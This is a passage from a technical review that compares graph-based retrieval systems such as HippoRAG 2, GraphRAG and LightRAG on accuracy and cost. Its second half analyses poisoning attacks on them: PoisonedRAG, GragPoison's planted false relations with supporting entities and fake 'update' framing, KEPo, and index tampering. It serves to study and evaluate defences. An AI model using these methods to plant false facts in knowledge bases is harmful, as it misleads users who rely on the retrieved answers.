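In 2024, HippoRAG's clearest success was in finding all the evidence for a question. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues measured how often the top five results included every needed passage:

| Questions with every needed passage (%) | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERTv2 | 16.1 | 37.1 | 59.0 |
| HippoRAG | 22.4 | 75.7 | 57.9 |

Answer quality followed the same pattern. Compared with ColBERTv2, HippoRAG raised F1 by 16.2 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 3.4 on MuSiQue, but lowered it by 2.7 on HotpotQA. The researchers attribute the HotpotQA result partly to context lost in the graph and partly to the questions, which depend less on combining facts from different passages.

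### Stronger embedding models

The following year, for the HippoRAG 2 paper, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues replaced ColBERTv2 with NV-Embed-v2, a seven-billion-parameter embedding model, for ordinary retrieval. Its recall@5 rose from 49.2% to 69.7% on MuSiQue and from 79.3% to 94.5% on HotpotQA. The first HippoRAG's recall barely changed with the same model, reaching 53.2% and 77.3%. HippoRAG uses embeddings only to compare names and short phrases, so a model that represents whole passages better helps it little. Of the three multi-hop sets, it kept its lead over ordinary retrieval only on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

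HippoRAG 2 benefits more from better embeddings because it compares the whole question with triples and passages. On MuSiQue, it raised recall@5 by 5.0 to 5.6 points over ordinary retrieval with each of three large embedding models.

The next table gives F1 scores for the answers Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave after reading the retrieved text. LV-Eval is a set of multi-hop questions with names and keywords replaced so that the model can't rely on memory.

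| Test set | NV-Embed-v2 | HippoRAG 2 | HippoRAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 61.9 | 63.3 | 55.3 | 46.9 | 16.6 |
| PopQA | 55.7 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 48.1 | 2.4 |
| MuSiQue | 45.7 | 48.6 | 35.1 | 38.5 | 1.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 61.5 | 71.0 | 71.8 | 58.6 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA | 75.3 | 75.5 | 63.5 | 68.6 | 2.4 |
| LV-Eval | 9.8 | 12.9 | 8.4 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| NarrativeQA | 25.7 | 25.9 | 16.3 | 23.0 | 3.7 |
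| Average | 57.0 | 59.8 | 53.1 | 49.6 | 6.6 |

HippoRAG 2 leads ordinary retrieval by 2.8 points on average, but nearly two-thirds of that lead comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions were generated from a knowledge graph. Without that set, the lead is 1.2 points. The averages count every question equally, so LV-Eval, with 124 questions, and NarrativeQA, with 293, have little influence on them. On HotpotQA, the lead is only 0.2 points, probably because ordinary retrieval already finds nearly all the needed passages.

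The paper also reports an average improvement of seven points on multi-hop tasks, which matches the gain in recall@5 on MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA. The F1 gain on those datasets averages only 4.2 points, so some of the extra passages retrieved evidently don't change the answer.

HippoRAG 2's developers ran this comparison themselves. They fairly gave all the graph systems the same extractor and embedding model, and HippoRAG 2 kept a similar lead when GPT-4o-mini replaced Llama (58.1 against 55.7). But HippoRAG 2 calls a language model to filter triples for each question, while the ordinary retriever had no comparable step, such as a reranker to reorder its results. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain a reranker could have achieved without a graph.

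### LightRAG's implausible score

LightRAG's average of 6.6 is far below the 38.4 that the same model scored without retrieval. On PopQA, LightRAG lowered F1 from 32.5 to 2.4. Poor retrieval alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop, because the model could still have answered from what it learned in training.

One possible cause is the format of the answers. GraphRAG and LightRAG write their own responses, which the researchers had a model rephrase as short answers. F1 penalises long answers, but wordiness can't explain the PopQA score. LightRAG's exact match there was 2.1%, almost the same as its F1, so the answers that weren't exactly right shared almost no words with the accepted ones. Refusals or a fault in the set-up seem more likely. With GPT-4o-mini, LightRAG's average rose to 13.9, still well below that model's 33.1 without retrieval. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues do not explain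 either result.

LightRAG did much better on *GraphRAG-Bench*, the test set introduced in *When to use Graphs in RAG*. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 58.6 on simple factual questions about novels and 63.3 on medical ones, within about three points of HippoRAG 2 on both. The scoring is more forgiving because it combines factual agreement with similarity of meaning, but a system that fails on nearly every question could not score this well. The 6.6 should therefore not count as evidence against LightRAG's design.

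### Independent tests

GraphRAG-Bench uses one collection of cancer-treatment guidelines and one of little-known novels from before the twentieth century. Its questions have four levels of difficulty, from finding a single fact to creative retelling, such as writing a newspaper article about an event in a novel. The table shows answer accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. Ordinary retrieval includes a reranker, and GraphRAG uses local search.

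| Questions | Ordinary retrieval | HippoRAG 2 | LightRAG | GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels: single facts | 60.9 | 60.1 | 58.6 | 49.3 |
| Novels: complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| Novels: summaries | 51.3 | 64.1 | 48.9 | 64.4 |
| Novels: creative | 38.3 | 48.3 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| Medical: single facts | 64.7 | 66.3 | 63.3 | 38.6 |
| Medical: complex reasoning | 58.6 | 62.0 | 61.3 | 47.0 |
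| Medical: summaries | 65.8 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 41.9 |
| Medical: creative | 60.6 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 53.1 |

With GPT-4o-mini, HippoRAG 2 beats ordinary retrieval by 10.5 points on complex questions about novels and by 3.4 points on complex medical questions, even though ordinary retrieval uses a reranker. With Qwen2.5-14B, its lead is about eight points on both. GraphRAG's medical results depend much more on the model. Its score on complex medical questions rises from 47.0 with GPT-4o-mini to 61.6 with Qwen, which puts it ahead of ordinary retrieval.

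As with 2WikiMultiHopQA, the way the questions were made may favour graphs. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to turn the text into a network of concepts, then generated questions from chains and clusters in that network.

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, used existing test sets instead. They split all documents into chunks of about 256 tokens, used the same embedding model (OpenAI's older text-embedding-ada-002) for every system, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write the answers. The two sets not yet described are MultiHop-RAG, which mixes several kinds of multi-hop question with some that the collection can't answer, and NovelQA, which has 21 types of question about novels.

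| Test set (measure) | Ordinary retrieval | HippoRAG 2 | GraphRAG local | GraphRAG global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (F1) | 64.8 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | 60.0 | 63.0 | 61.7 | 45.2 |
| MultiHop-RAG (accuracy, %) | 67.0 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 64.4 |
| NovelQA (accuracy, %) | 57.1 | 56.5 | 53.0 | 39.2 |

HippoRAG 2 gains about three points on both multi-hop sets but loses nearly four points on Natural Questions, where its developers had found a small gain. The evidence that it does better on multi-hop questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it never does worse on simple ones.

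On MultiHop-RAG, the gain comes almost entirely from questions about the order or timing of events. HippoRAG 2 answers 49.9% of these correctly, compared with 30.7% for ordinary retrieval. Ordinary retrieval does better on unanswerable questions, for which the correct response is that the information is insufficient. It gets 96.0% of those right, compared with 85.7% for HippoRAG 2, 80.1% for GraphRAG's local search and 19.3% for GraphRAG's global search. Connected but irrelevant material may make the model more likely to guess.

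A better extractor doesn't solve this problem. When Han and colleagues built the graph for GraphRAG's local search with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for the answers, overall accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.1%, but accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell from 88.7% to 81.1%.

Ordinary retrieval and GraphRAG also succeed on different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, 13.6% of questions were answered correctly only by GraphRAG's local search and 11.6% only by ordinary retrieval. Giving the 70B model the results of both improved on the better system by 6.4%, while choosing one system for each question improved on it by 1.1%. Combining the results also gives the model more text, so the graph may not account for all of the 6.4% gain.

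Edge and colleagues designed global search for questions about a whole collection, so short factual answers are an unfair test of it. They found that it beat ordinary retrieval on whole-collection questions, with a language model as the judge. Han and colleagues used the same kind of judging on questions about particular people and events, and found that swapping the order of two summaries could reverse the verdict. Order affected GPT-5.4 less than GPT-4o, but still affected it. In either order, the judge preferred ordinary retrieval for comprehensiveness and global search for diversity.

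### Searching repeatedly

In the 2024 tests, IRCoT, which searches repeatedly instead of using a graph, beat single-step HippoRAG on two of the three sets when it used ColBERTv2. Combining it with HippoRAG gave the best result on all three:

| Recall@5 (%) | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 |
| IRCoT with ColBERTv2 | 53.7 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| IRCoT with HippoRAG | 57.6 | 93.9 | 83.0 |

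HippoRAG's main advantage over IRCoT was speed. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues report that its retrieval was 6 to 13 times faster. They also report that it was 10 to 20 times cheaper in the abstract, but 10 to 30 times cheaper in the main text. These ratios cover only the work done for each question, not building the graph.

Han and colleagues found that IRCoT, which searches repeatedly as the model reasons, generally improved both ordinary and graph-based systems, especially on multi-hop questions. Even with IRCoT, the graph systems usually stayed ahead on MultiHop-RAG, and ordinary retrieval stayed ahead on Natural Questions. So repeated search doesn't make a graph redundant, at least on these tests.

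### Agents and long contexts

Some questions need far more evidence than a few passages can hold. In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on two sets of such questions, CorpusQA and Loong, in September 2026. CorpusQA questions require combining information from hundreds of documents, about a million tokens in total. Loong uses academic papers, financial reports and legal cases, with 50,000 to 250,000 tokens per question in the versions tested. All the systems below used the same small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

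| System | Approach | CorpusQA (% correct) | Loong (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3Con | Summarises and structures the documents for each question | 70.6 | 37.4 |
| StructRAG | Chooses a structure, such as a table, for each question | 50.8 | 23.7 |
| Recursive Language Models | Writes code and calls itself on parts of the task | 27.4 | 29.0 |
| CodeAgent | Writes code to explore the documents | 23.7 | 29.0 |
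| HippoRAG 2 | Ranks chunks with a graph | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| A-RAG | Searches repeatedly by keyword and meaning | 10.3 | 9.6 |

HippoRAG 2 correctly answers 46.7% of Loong's questions when the evidence is in one document, 13.3% when it must compare documents, and 0.3% when it must follow a chain of reasoning. The last score is very low for a system designed to connect facts, but Loong differs greatly from MuSiQue, where two to four short passages are enough to answer a question.

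The set-up also put HippoRAG 2 at a disadvantage. Theologitis and colleagues limited the cost of extraction by using chunks of about 8,000 tokens for CorpusQA and 3,000 for Loong. Extractors miss more facts in long passages, and a triple is less useful for locating evidence when it points to thousands of words. The same researchers developed R3Con, the winning system.

The test didn't include ordinary retrieval with a single search, so it can't show whether the graph helped. A-RAG is the closest substitute, and its scores are almost the same as HippoRAG 2's. Both systems depend on finding a limited number of relevant chunks, which works poorly for questions about hundreds of documents, whether or not the system uses a graph.

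A general coding agent can do much better. Theologitis and colleagues put the CorpusQA documents in a folder and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to answer from the files. With Claude Sonnet 5, it got 70% of the questions right. Part of its lead over HippoRAG 2 comes from the stronger model, but the two coding agents that used Qwen also got more than twice as many questions right as HippoRAG 2.

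There is much less evidence on long-context models, which can read a whole collection at once. Theologitis and colleagues asked who died because of Dracula during his voyage to England and his stay there. The answer, 13 people, has to be pieced together from letters, diaries and a ship's log. HippoRAG 2 failed because the ship's crew never identify Dracula, so its graph didn't link him to their deaths. Qwen also failed when given the whole novel, about 220,000 tokens. But this was a single question put to a small model, so it is weak evidence of what the leading models can do with long contexts.

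### Tokens, money and delay

Graph systems differ more in cost than in accuracy. *When to use Graphs in RAG* gives these average token counts per question for the novels:

| System | Tokens per question |
|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 879 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1,008 |
| HippoRAG | 7,208 |
| GraphRAG local | 38,707 |
| LightRAG | 100,832 |
| GraphRAG global | 331,375 |

The paper is inconsistent about the largest token counts. In the text, LightRAG's prompts are about 10,000 tokens long and global search's are 7,800 to 40,000, depending on the task. Even by the lower figures, LightRAG uses about ten times as many tokens as HippoRAG 2.

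HippoRAG 2's own figure probably leaves out the tokens used by the triple filter, whose long prompt includes several worked examples. Han and colleagues counted the filter's tokens separately on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, and LongBench-v2, a test of reasoning over long documents. The table gives the total for each test in millions of tokens.

| Stage | LoCoMo: ordinary | LoCoMo: HippoRAG 2 | LongBench-v2: ordinary | LongBench-v2: HippoRAG 2 |
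|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the graph | 0 | 1.18 | 0 | 184.5 |
| Filtering triples | 0 | 11.30 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Answering | 4.72 | 4.72 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total language-model tokens | 4.72 | 17.20 | 0.62 | 186.6 |

On both tests, HippoRAG 2 uses about 2.4 times as many tokens for filtering as for answering. Even after the graph is built, it therefore uses about 3.4 times as many language-model tokens per question as ordinary retrieval. On LoCoMo, it scored 52.5 overall, against 51.1 for ordinary retrieval. On LongBench-v2, it did better than ordinary retrieval on questions about several documents (40.3 against 35.1) but worse on those about a single document (33.8 against 37.5).

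Building a graph takes a larger share of a system's language-model tokens when fewer questions use the graph. For HippoRAG 2, that share is 7% on LoCoMo and 99% on LongBench-v2. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025) compared 12 systems in *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* and found that GraphRAG's community reports take more tokens and time to build than any other kind of index.

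Han and colleagues took 135 seconds to prepare MultiHop-RAG for ordinary retrieval and 5,560 seconds to prepare it for GraphRAG. Searching, apparently for the whole set of questions, took 1,724 seconds with ordinary retrieval and 1,249 with GraphRAG. A simpler system that used a language model to expand the question's entities and then followed their links took 14,434 seconds. Search time therefore depends more on whether the system calls a language model during the search than on whether it uses a graph. Han and colleagues did not time HippoRAG 2, but its filter also calls a language model once before the walk begins.

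Agents can cost far more per question. On CorpusQA, Claude Code with Sonnet 5 cost $1,625 in total, while R3Con with Qwen cost $439. The reported percentages imply 329 questions, or about $4.90 and $1.30 per question. HippoRAG 2 cost more than R3Con with the same model, probably because it had to build a new graph for each question's documents. Building a graph is more worthwhile for a stable collection that many people will query.

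## Where an adversary can act, and why ordinary poisoning weakens

A graph system processes its documents several times before anyone asks a question, so an attacker has more places to interfere than in ordinary retrieval. The same processing hinders PoisonedRAG, the best-known poisoning attack on ordinary retrieval. Liang and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG succeeded 10 to 34 percentage points less often on graph systems than on ordinary ones. However, the reasons are mostly untested, and another test found much higher success rates.

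### Points of entry

An attacker can interfere at six points, listed here in pipeline order:

1. **Source documents.** The attacker adds a document or changes the words of an existing one.
2. **Extraction.** The attacker doesn't control the language model that extracts triples, but can choose wording that leads it to extract a false relation.
3. **Merging of entities.** In GraphRAG, a planted text that names an existing entity can add its claims to that entity's merged description. In HippoRAG, a shared phrase or a synonym edge links the planted passage to genuine ones.
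4. **Summaries.** A false relation can pass into a community report, which the system may use for questions the attacker never considered.
5. **Stored index.** Someone with write access can change edges, summaries or scores without touching a document.
6. **Question.** A change in the question's wording can change the seed nodes.

An attacker who can only supply documents still influences extraction, merging and summaries, because the system carries the planted text through all three. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a thesis on a LightRAG system for UK building regulations, reports that some questions still got the attacker's answer even though a filter kept every planted chunk out of the prompt. For two of these questions, the author captured six full prompts and found the false claim among the entity or relation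 descriptions in all six.

### What each attacker needs

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that the attacker can add a few texts to the collection. GragPoison and KEPo, two attacks designed for graphs, also add text, while TKPA and UKPA change existing text. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (Park, Le and Cooper, 2026) assumes that the attacker can write to the finished index.

| Attack | Access | What the attacker must know |
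|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Add text | The target question; one version also needs the retriever's parameters |
| GragPoison | Add text | The target questions, from which the attacker infers the relations involved |
| KEPo | Add text | The target question and some true facts to build on |
| TKPA | Edit text | The passages and the target question |
| UKPA | Edit text | The passages |
| Hop-Decayed Influence | Write to the index | A representative set of questions, and the graph itself |
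| Tampering with the question | Alter the question | The user's question and how its wording affects the seeds |

Adding text is the easiest kind of access for an attacker to get, especially if the system collects pages from the open web. The attacker can publish a website without anyone's approval, and then only needs the crawler to include it. A closed collection is harder to reach, but it may still take in outside documents. The LightRAG thesis points out that collections of regulations come from many sources and change by amendment, so a document of uncertain origin could plausibly be added.

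Anyone can add or edit text on a public wiki, but other editors may remove it. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. An attack on a few questions needs far fewer, but each edit must remain until the system copies the page. PoisonedRAG's texts seem unlikely to last long in an encyclopedia because each one contains a copy of the target question.

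More fluent text may do better. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack that starts from a relevant passage and keeps it readable. In a small study, reviewers rated 78% of its passages likely to survive review, compared with 12% for an earlier attack that produces meaningless text. Nobody submitted the passages to a real site, so Qian treats this as preliminary evidence of how plausible they look.

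Writing to the index usually takes an insider or a compromised database. Park and colleagues note that GraphRAG systems keep summaries in plain files and scores in unprotected caches, with no separate check for tampering. They acknowledge that an attacker won't have write access in some deployments. They assume the attacker can't read the original documents or rebuild the index, but an insider who can write to the database could often alter the stored text too. The attack is therefore more relevant to companies that protect their documents better than their index.

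Most of these attackers must also predict what users will ask. This is realistic for common questions, such as who runs a well-known company, but much less so for the long, specific questions that graph systems are meant to answer.

### How PoisonedRAG works

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer. In one example from Zou and colleagues, the question is who runs OpenAI and the wrong answer is Tim Cook. The planted text must both rank high in retrieval for the question and lead the model to give the wrong answer.

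These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer, while a persuasive false statement might not rank high enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text from two parts. One part makes the text resemble the question. A language model writes the other part, which should lead to the wrong answer even when it is the only context.

If the attacker knows the retriever's parameters, a program can optimise the second part to bring the text's vector closer to the question's. Otherwise, the attacker uses the question as the second part. This simpler version succeeded on 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 clean ones. None of the five attacks that Zou and colleagues compared it with reached 70%.

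### Results on graph systems

Liang and colleagues ran the simpler version against plain RAG, GraphRAG's local search and LightRAG. They used question sets on geography, medicine and cyber-security, and another based on MuSiQue. Each set had about 300 questions, and for each question they planted five texts of at most 30 tokens. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

| Question set | Plain RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
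|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| Geography | 71.6 | 59.3 | 61.9 |
| Medicine | 69.5 | 58.9 | 56.8 |
| Cyber-security | 97.4 | 68.4 | 63.2 |

The attack does worse on both graph systems in every set, by about 30 points on MuSiQue and cyber-security and by 10 to 13 on the other two. The graph systems differ from each other by at most 5.2 points, which could be chance with about 300 questions.

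One of the cyber-security questions asks how to mitigate the malware Stuxnet. The correct answer requires two facts: Stuxnet uses a technique called DLL injection, and the measure "behavior prevention on endpoint" mitigates it. PoisonedRAG's text omits DLL injection and directly names the wrong measures. In plain RAG, this text resembles the question more closely than either genuine fact does and appears to answer it in one step.

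The comparison also gave plain RAG less room for clean text. The paper's settings suggest that plain RAG retrieved only three chunks, while LightRAG's limit was 60 items. If the planted texts were in separate chunks, they could have taken all three places and left the model no clean text. Liang and colleagues did not test plain RAG with more chunks, so part of the drop may come from the amount of context rather than the graph.

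### Three proposed causes

Liang and colleagues give three reasons for the drop, but they don't test any of them separately for PoisonedRAG. Their evidence comes from testing their own attack, GragPoison, with different parts removed.

One proposed cause is that extraction loses or rewrites the planted text. In GraphRAG's local search, copying the question into a document helps only if the copy affects an entity description. Liang and colleagues don't report how many of PoisonedRAG's texts survived extraction. GragPoison spreads its texts over different chunks, which gives the extractor several chances to pick them up, and they found that it lost 4.2 points on average without this spreading. This suggests that extraction misses some planted facts, but the effect is much smaller than the drop on MuSiQue.

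Another is that the clean text prevails when it conflicts with the planted text. Liang and colleagues did not report how often the extractor, given both versions, wrote the accurate one. Planted documents may not share a chunk with the genuine text, so the conflict may arise only when the system merges descriptions or writes the answer. The indirect evidence is stronger here. GragPoison presents its false facts as recent changes, and removing the later dates lowered its success by 18.3 points on average. A plain contradiction therefore seems to work less well than a supposed update.

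The remaining explanation is that GraphRAG ranks relations by degree, and an entity that appears only in planted text has few edges. In the Stuxnet example, "DLL injection" would have many edges and a newly introduced measure would have hardly any. The tests allowed only five relations per prompt, so a low-ranked relation could easily be left out. When Liang and colleagues added three supporting relations to each of GragPoison's false ones, the attack's success rose by 40 to 60 points. This is the largest effect of the three, but degree may not explain all of it, because the supporting relations also add more false text and can change which community reports the system retrieves.

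Low degree should matter less in HippoRAG 2, because a passage that contains the question would get one of the largest passage seed weights. A triple that states the false answer could also match the question closely and pass the filter.

The LightRAG thesis shows more directly that, in the system it tested, the attack often failed after retrieval because the model didn't adopt the planted text. The thesis used PoisonedRAG-style passages for 150 questions about building regulations, split into two halves. Even with one planted passage per question, every answer cited it. Increasing the number to five raised the planted share of cited references from 22% to about 42%. The share of answers that gave the attacker's value in place of the right one rose from 16.0% to 21.8% in one half and from 10.7% to 26.7% in the other.

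That finding is evidence against lost text and low degree as general explanations. But it may not apply to Liang and colleagues' LightRAG tests, because the two studies used different versions and settings.

The thesis also reports a run without the graph, in which LightRAG retrieved chunks by vector similarity alone. With five planted passages, it answered 53 of 75 targeted questions correctly, or 71%. With the graph, the right value was missing from 60% of the answers to the same questions, so at most 40% could have been correct. Liang and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The author draws no conclusion about what the graph adds, partly because the run without it covered each question once instead of three times. Still, the gap of at least 31 points is a reason not to assume that a graph protects against planted text.

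### What counts as success

Liang and colleagues count any incorrect answer as a successful attack, even if the system would have got the question wrong anyway. They don't report how often each system answered the target questions incorrectly without an attack. They report a "clean accuracy" of 100%, but this only means that answers to other questions stayed the same after the attack, whether or not they were correct.

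The missing error rate could explain some of the results. Suppose a system gets a share e of the questions wrong without an attack, and the attack spoils a share a of the rest. The measured success rate is then:

e + (1 − e)a

If the attack spoiled half of the correct answers in both systems, initial error rates of 39% for plain RAG and 18% for GraphRAG would almost exactly reproduce the medical results. That difference is plausible because Liang and colleagues generated the questions from paths in GraphRAG's own graph, so the graph was sure to contain the facts, while plain RAG had to find them in three chunks. Explaining the MuSiQue results the same way would require initial error rates of 77% and 15%, so the drop there is more likely to be at least partly real.

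The paper also tests targeted attacks, which succeed only if the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. PoisonedRAG's rates on GraphRAG are the same as before to the first decimal place in all four sets. If both scores are correct, GraphRAG's only wrong answers on about 1,200 multi-hop questions were the ones the attacker chose. It seems more likely that the paper printed one set of scores twice.

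Other researchers have tested PoisonedRAG with different measures:

| Test | System | Texts per question | What counts as success | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Plain RAG | 5 | The answer contains the attacker's answer | 97 |
| Qian | Plain RAG | 1 | A model judges that the answer endorses the attacker's | 48.2 |
| Liang and colleagues | GraphRAG | 5 | Any wrong answer | 57.6–68.4 |
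| Park and colleagues | GraphRAG | Not stated | A correct answer becomes wrong | 80.4–80.7 |
| Park and colleagues | HippoRAG 2 | Not stated | A correct answer becomes wrong | 81.5–85.9 |
| LightRAG thesis | LightRAG | 5 | The attacker's value replaces the right one | 21.8–26.7 |

Zou and colleagues and Qian both tested plain RAG on Natural Questions, but their results differ by almost 49 points. Qian planted fewer texts, used a smaller collection and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Matching words is a more lenient test, because an answer that mentions the attacker's claim only to reject it still counts as a success. The thesis has the strictest rule in the table, so its low rates don't mean that the system resisted the attack. Between 60% and 62% of the system's answers lacked the right value, close to what Liang and colleagues found for LightRAG when they counted any wrong answer.

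The number of planted texts can also distort comparisons between attacks. In the tests for *KEPo*, PoisonedRAG used five texts per question and every other attack used one.

Park and colleagues' rates are harder to reconcile with Liang and colleagues'. The models don't explain the difference, because both groups used GPT-4o-mini and the same OpenAI embedding model. Errors that existed before the attack don't explain it either. Park and colleagues already exclude them by counting only answers that change from right to wrong, and excluding them from Liang and colleagues' results would lower those rates and widen the gap.

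The two studies used different questions. Park and colleagues used samples of 1,000 from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whereas Liang and colleagues generated most of theirs. Park and colleagues also don't explain how they ran PoisonedRAG, and another of their results suggests a different set-up. They report that PoisonedRAG changed between 0.32 and 1.36 answers per modification. With five texts per question and a success rate near 80%, it would change about 0.16 answers per modification, unless many untargeted answers changed too.

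Their formula is unclear as well. It divides by all target questions, which would mean that GraphRAG answered more than 80% of them correctly before the attack. But GraphRAG's F1 in the HippoRAG 2 paper was below 70 on both sets, so they probably divided by only the questions it answered correctly before the attack.

Park and colleagues did not test plain RAG, so their results can't show whether a graph weakens PoisonedRAG. The results do show that rates for graph systems can exceed the 57% to 68% range.

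### Text that reaches the index intact

In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier poisoning tests for assuming that the system indexes planted text exactly as the attacker wrote it. Real systems first split documents into chunks, and the attacker doesn't know where the boundaries will fall. A boundary can separate the part that resembles the question from the part that gives the false answer, so that neither chunk meets both of PoisonedRAG's conditions. Many tests avoid this problem by using documents too short to split.

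Hu and colleagues also criticize tests for using the exact question the attacker prepared for. In their experiments, slightly rephrasing the question could halve an attack's success. PoisonedRAG probably has this weakness, since its simpler version copies the question word for word.

Splitting documents into chunks probably had little effect on Liang and colleagues' results for plain RAG and LightRAG. Their chunks were 1,200 tokens long and overlapped by 100, so a planted text of 30 tokens would always appear whole in at least one chunk. But inside a long document, the planted text would share its chunk with more than a thousand other tokens, and the chunk's vector would mostly reflect those. A planted text that works as a short separate document may therefore fail as a sentence on a long web page.

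An attacker can prepare for these conditions. Hu and colleagues trained a language model to write planted text that still works after splitting and rephrasing. Under realistic conditions, this text was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at making systems give a chosen wrong answer, and the attacker didn't need to know how the target system processes its documents.

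## Adding documents that plant false relations

PoisonedRAG plants a wrong answer to each question separately. Liang and colleagues designed GragPoison to plant false relations that several questions depend on. It also adds supporting text that makes each false relation rank higher in the graph. On GraphRAG, GragPoison raised the attack success rate from 57.6% to 89.2% on MuSiQue and from 68.4% to 96.4% on cyber-security questions. A later attack, KEPo, adds a made-up history in which the true fact is replaced by the false one.

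### One false relation, several questions

Suppose an attacker wants a system to give wrong answers about how to mitigate and how to detect the Stuxnet malware. Both answers depend on Stuxnet's use of DLL injection. With GragPoison, the attacker plants a single false relation, that Stuxnet uses process hollowing, a different technique. The system then looks up how to mitigate and detect process hollowing, so both answers are wrong even if the information it finds about that technique is accurate.

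The attacker can't see the graph, so they use a language model to break each question into steps and infer which relations the answer depends on. For example, the model can infer that two questions depend on which technique Stuxnet uses without identifying that technique correctly.

The attacker then looks for the smallest group of relations that covers every target question. This is the set cover problem, which has no known fast exact solution. GragPoison uses a greedy method that repeatedly picks the relation covering the most remaining questions. This can select more relations than necessary. Suppose relation A covers questions 1 to 4, B covers 1, 2 and 5, and C covers 3, 4 and 6. The greedy method picks A first and then still needs B and C, although B and C alone would cover all six questions. Liang and colleagues note that no polynomial-time method offers a better approximation.

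For each chosen relation, the attacker uses a model to replace the true object with a false one of the same type, keeping the rest of the wording. Both Stuxnet questions resemble a sentence about the techniques Stuxnet uses, so the planted text can match both without copying either.

### Outranking the true relation

As *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) points out, GragPoison only adds text, so the true relation stays in the graph alongside the false one. GraphRAG's local search ranks relations by combined degree, and both relations include Stuxnet, so their order depends on how many edges each technique has. If DLL injection has four edges and process hollowing has one, the true relation ranks higher.

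To reverse this, the attacker plants five supporting entities and links each to both process hollowing and Stuxnet. In the paper's example, one of these entities is a way to detect process hollowing. Process hollowing now has six edges, and the false relation ranks first.

The supporting entities also help the attacker raise the rank of community reports that cover them, because GraphRAG ranks reports by how many of the chosen entities they cover. The planted entities are closely linked, so they are likely to share a community. Liang and colleagues set GraphRAG to choose only five entities per question, so planted entities could fill all five places.

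### Results on GraphRAG

The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the attacker's model. The last two columns give the amount of planted text, in tokens per target question.

| Question set | PoisonedRAG success (%) | GragPoison success (%) | Questions per planted relation | PoisonedRAG tokens | GragPoison tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 57.6 | 89.2 | 3.4 | 148.3 | 122.3 |
| Geography | 59.3 | 76.1 | 3.4 | 154.2 | 104.7 |
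| Medicine | 58.9 | 75.8 | 3.2 | 164.8 | 133.0 |
| Cyber-security | 68.4 | 96.4 | 2.3 | 138.4 | 116.5 |

Errors the system would have made anyway inflate both attacks' scores, but they can't explain the gap, because both attacks were tested on the same system with the same questions. GragPoison did about as well on LightRAG, with success rates from 76.8% to 94.7%.

The planted relation appeared in the system's reasoning for 91.9% of the MuSiQue questions and 96.4% of the cyber-security ones. This is good evidence that the attack works by replacing a step in the reasoning.

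GragPoison used 16% to 32% less text than PoisonedRAG. The paper's abstract gives the figure as less than 68% of the text, which fits the geography set, but its introduction gives it as 68% less text. The results don't support the introduction's figure, because the reduction reached only 58% even with Llama 3.1-8B as the attacker's model, where it was larger.

The first three supporting relations raised the success rate by 40 to 60 points, but Liang and colleagues found that going from five to ten added only about one point. Repeating the planted text made little difference, so the new links seem to matter more than the amount of text.

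Five links have a large effect in such small graphs. The MuSiQue graph had 1,876 entities and 823 relations, so the average entity had fewer than one edge. A planted entity with six edges would be unusually well connected. In a collection where the true entity has hundreds of edges, five supporting entities would have much less effect.

The poison was also large compared with the collection. With about 300 questions and 3.4 questions per relation, the MuSiQue attack needed about 88 false relations. Each had ten supporting links, for a total of about 970 planted relations. If GraphRAG extracted them all, they would outnumber the genuine ones.

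Liang and colleagues tested the effect of size only within this range. Success fell from 92.5% with a quarter of the MuSiQue text to 89.2% with all of it. That is a small decline for a fourfold increase in text, but HippoRAG 2's graph for MuSiQue has about 45 times as many nodes as the largest graph they tested.

### Presenting a false claim as an update

Even when the false relation ranks first, the model's input may also include the true one. GragPoison therefore presents the false relation as a change from the true one. The planted text includes a recent date, a statement that the old relation no longer holds, and a reason for the change. Liang and colleagues removed these elements one at a time and tried a replacement entity that was less similar to the original. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell in each case.

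| Element removed | MuSiQue | Geography | Medicine | Cyber-security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later date | 19.4 | 15.8 | 4.9 | 32.9 | 18.3 |
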